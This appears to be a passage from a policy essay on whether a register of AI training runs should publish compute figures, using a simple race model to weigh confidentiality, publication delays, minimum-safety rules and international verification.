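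| Confidential | Nothing new, unless the figures leak | Nothing | Outsiders must trust the office, and rumours about rivals go uncorrected |

Judging by the models, a public register of training runs is most dangerous when two developers are nearly level, each thinks a small lead will decide the race, and no authority can enforce a minimum level of safety. The last condition matters a great deal. In the earlier example, two teams had capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4, and publication raised the risk of disaster from 20 to 80 per cent. Suppose a regulator now enforces a minimum safety of 0.7 on every team.

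The weaker team's best possible score is now 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7. The stronger team can therefore raise its safety to just under 0.9 and still win, because 1.6 − 0.9 is also 0.7. The risk falls to about 10 per cent, lower than it was under secrecy without the rule. The minimum limits how much risk the weaker team can take, which also lets the stronger team take less, so publication is less dangerous when a government can inspect developers and enforce its rules than when it only keeps a list.

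Delay gives less protection than it seems to. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a figure that is six months old will be about half the current one. A competitor that knows the growth rate can double the old figure to estimate the current one. The estimate will be rough, and that uncertainty may be enough to stop a developer from responding to a lead as small as the 0.2 in the example. A longer delay hides more but leaves false fears in place for longer, as in the missile gap.

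Developers learn about most of their rivals' models only when they are released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a similar delay in its race model, where rivals see a company's internal progress only after a lag. A register would shorten that lag if it published figures before a model's release. If it published them a year after release, competitors would learn little new, but researchers could compare what a company had promised with what it did.

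If officials published early only when the news was reassuring, such as a large gap that left no reason to hurry, developers would soon recognize the practice and take silence to mean that the race was close. A fixed timetable avoids this problem because developers can infer nothing from the date of publication.

Even without names, a published total can reveal how much computation a company used. If only two companies had runs above the threshold and the office published a total of 3 × 10^26 operations, a company that had used 1.2 × 10^26 would know that its rival had used 1.8 × 10^26. With fifteen companies, each would learn far less by subtracting its own figure, unless one of them accounted for most of the total.

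A confidential register should add least to rivalry. It also lets officials see both sides, which the teams in the models of rivalry never can. Officials could send inspectors to two developers who are nearly level, without telling either why. But confidentiality would rule out the kind of outside checking that exposed false or altered entries in registers of clinical trials and toxic releases.

Under national registration, American officials would receive American developers' filings, and Chinese officials would receive Chinese ones. Confidential registers would give neither government new information about the other, and public registers would do so only if the governments believed each other's figures. Two governments that wanted to agree on limits would need to exchange filings and have some way to verify them.

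The office could keep planned runs, current compute and results from unreleased models confidential, since close competitors would react to these. It could publish a finished model's compute a fixed time after release. It could immediately publish whether a developer had completed an outside safety evaluation and corrected the problems the evaluation found, since competition over this would encourage developers to do what the regulator wants. The evaluator, rather than the developer, would need to report the result.
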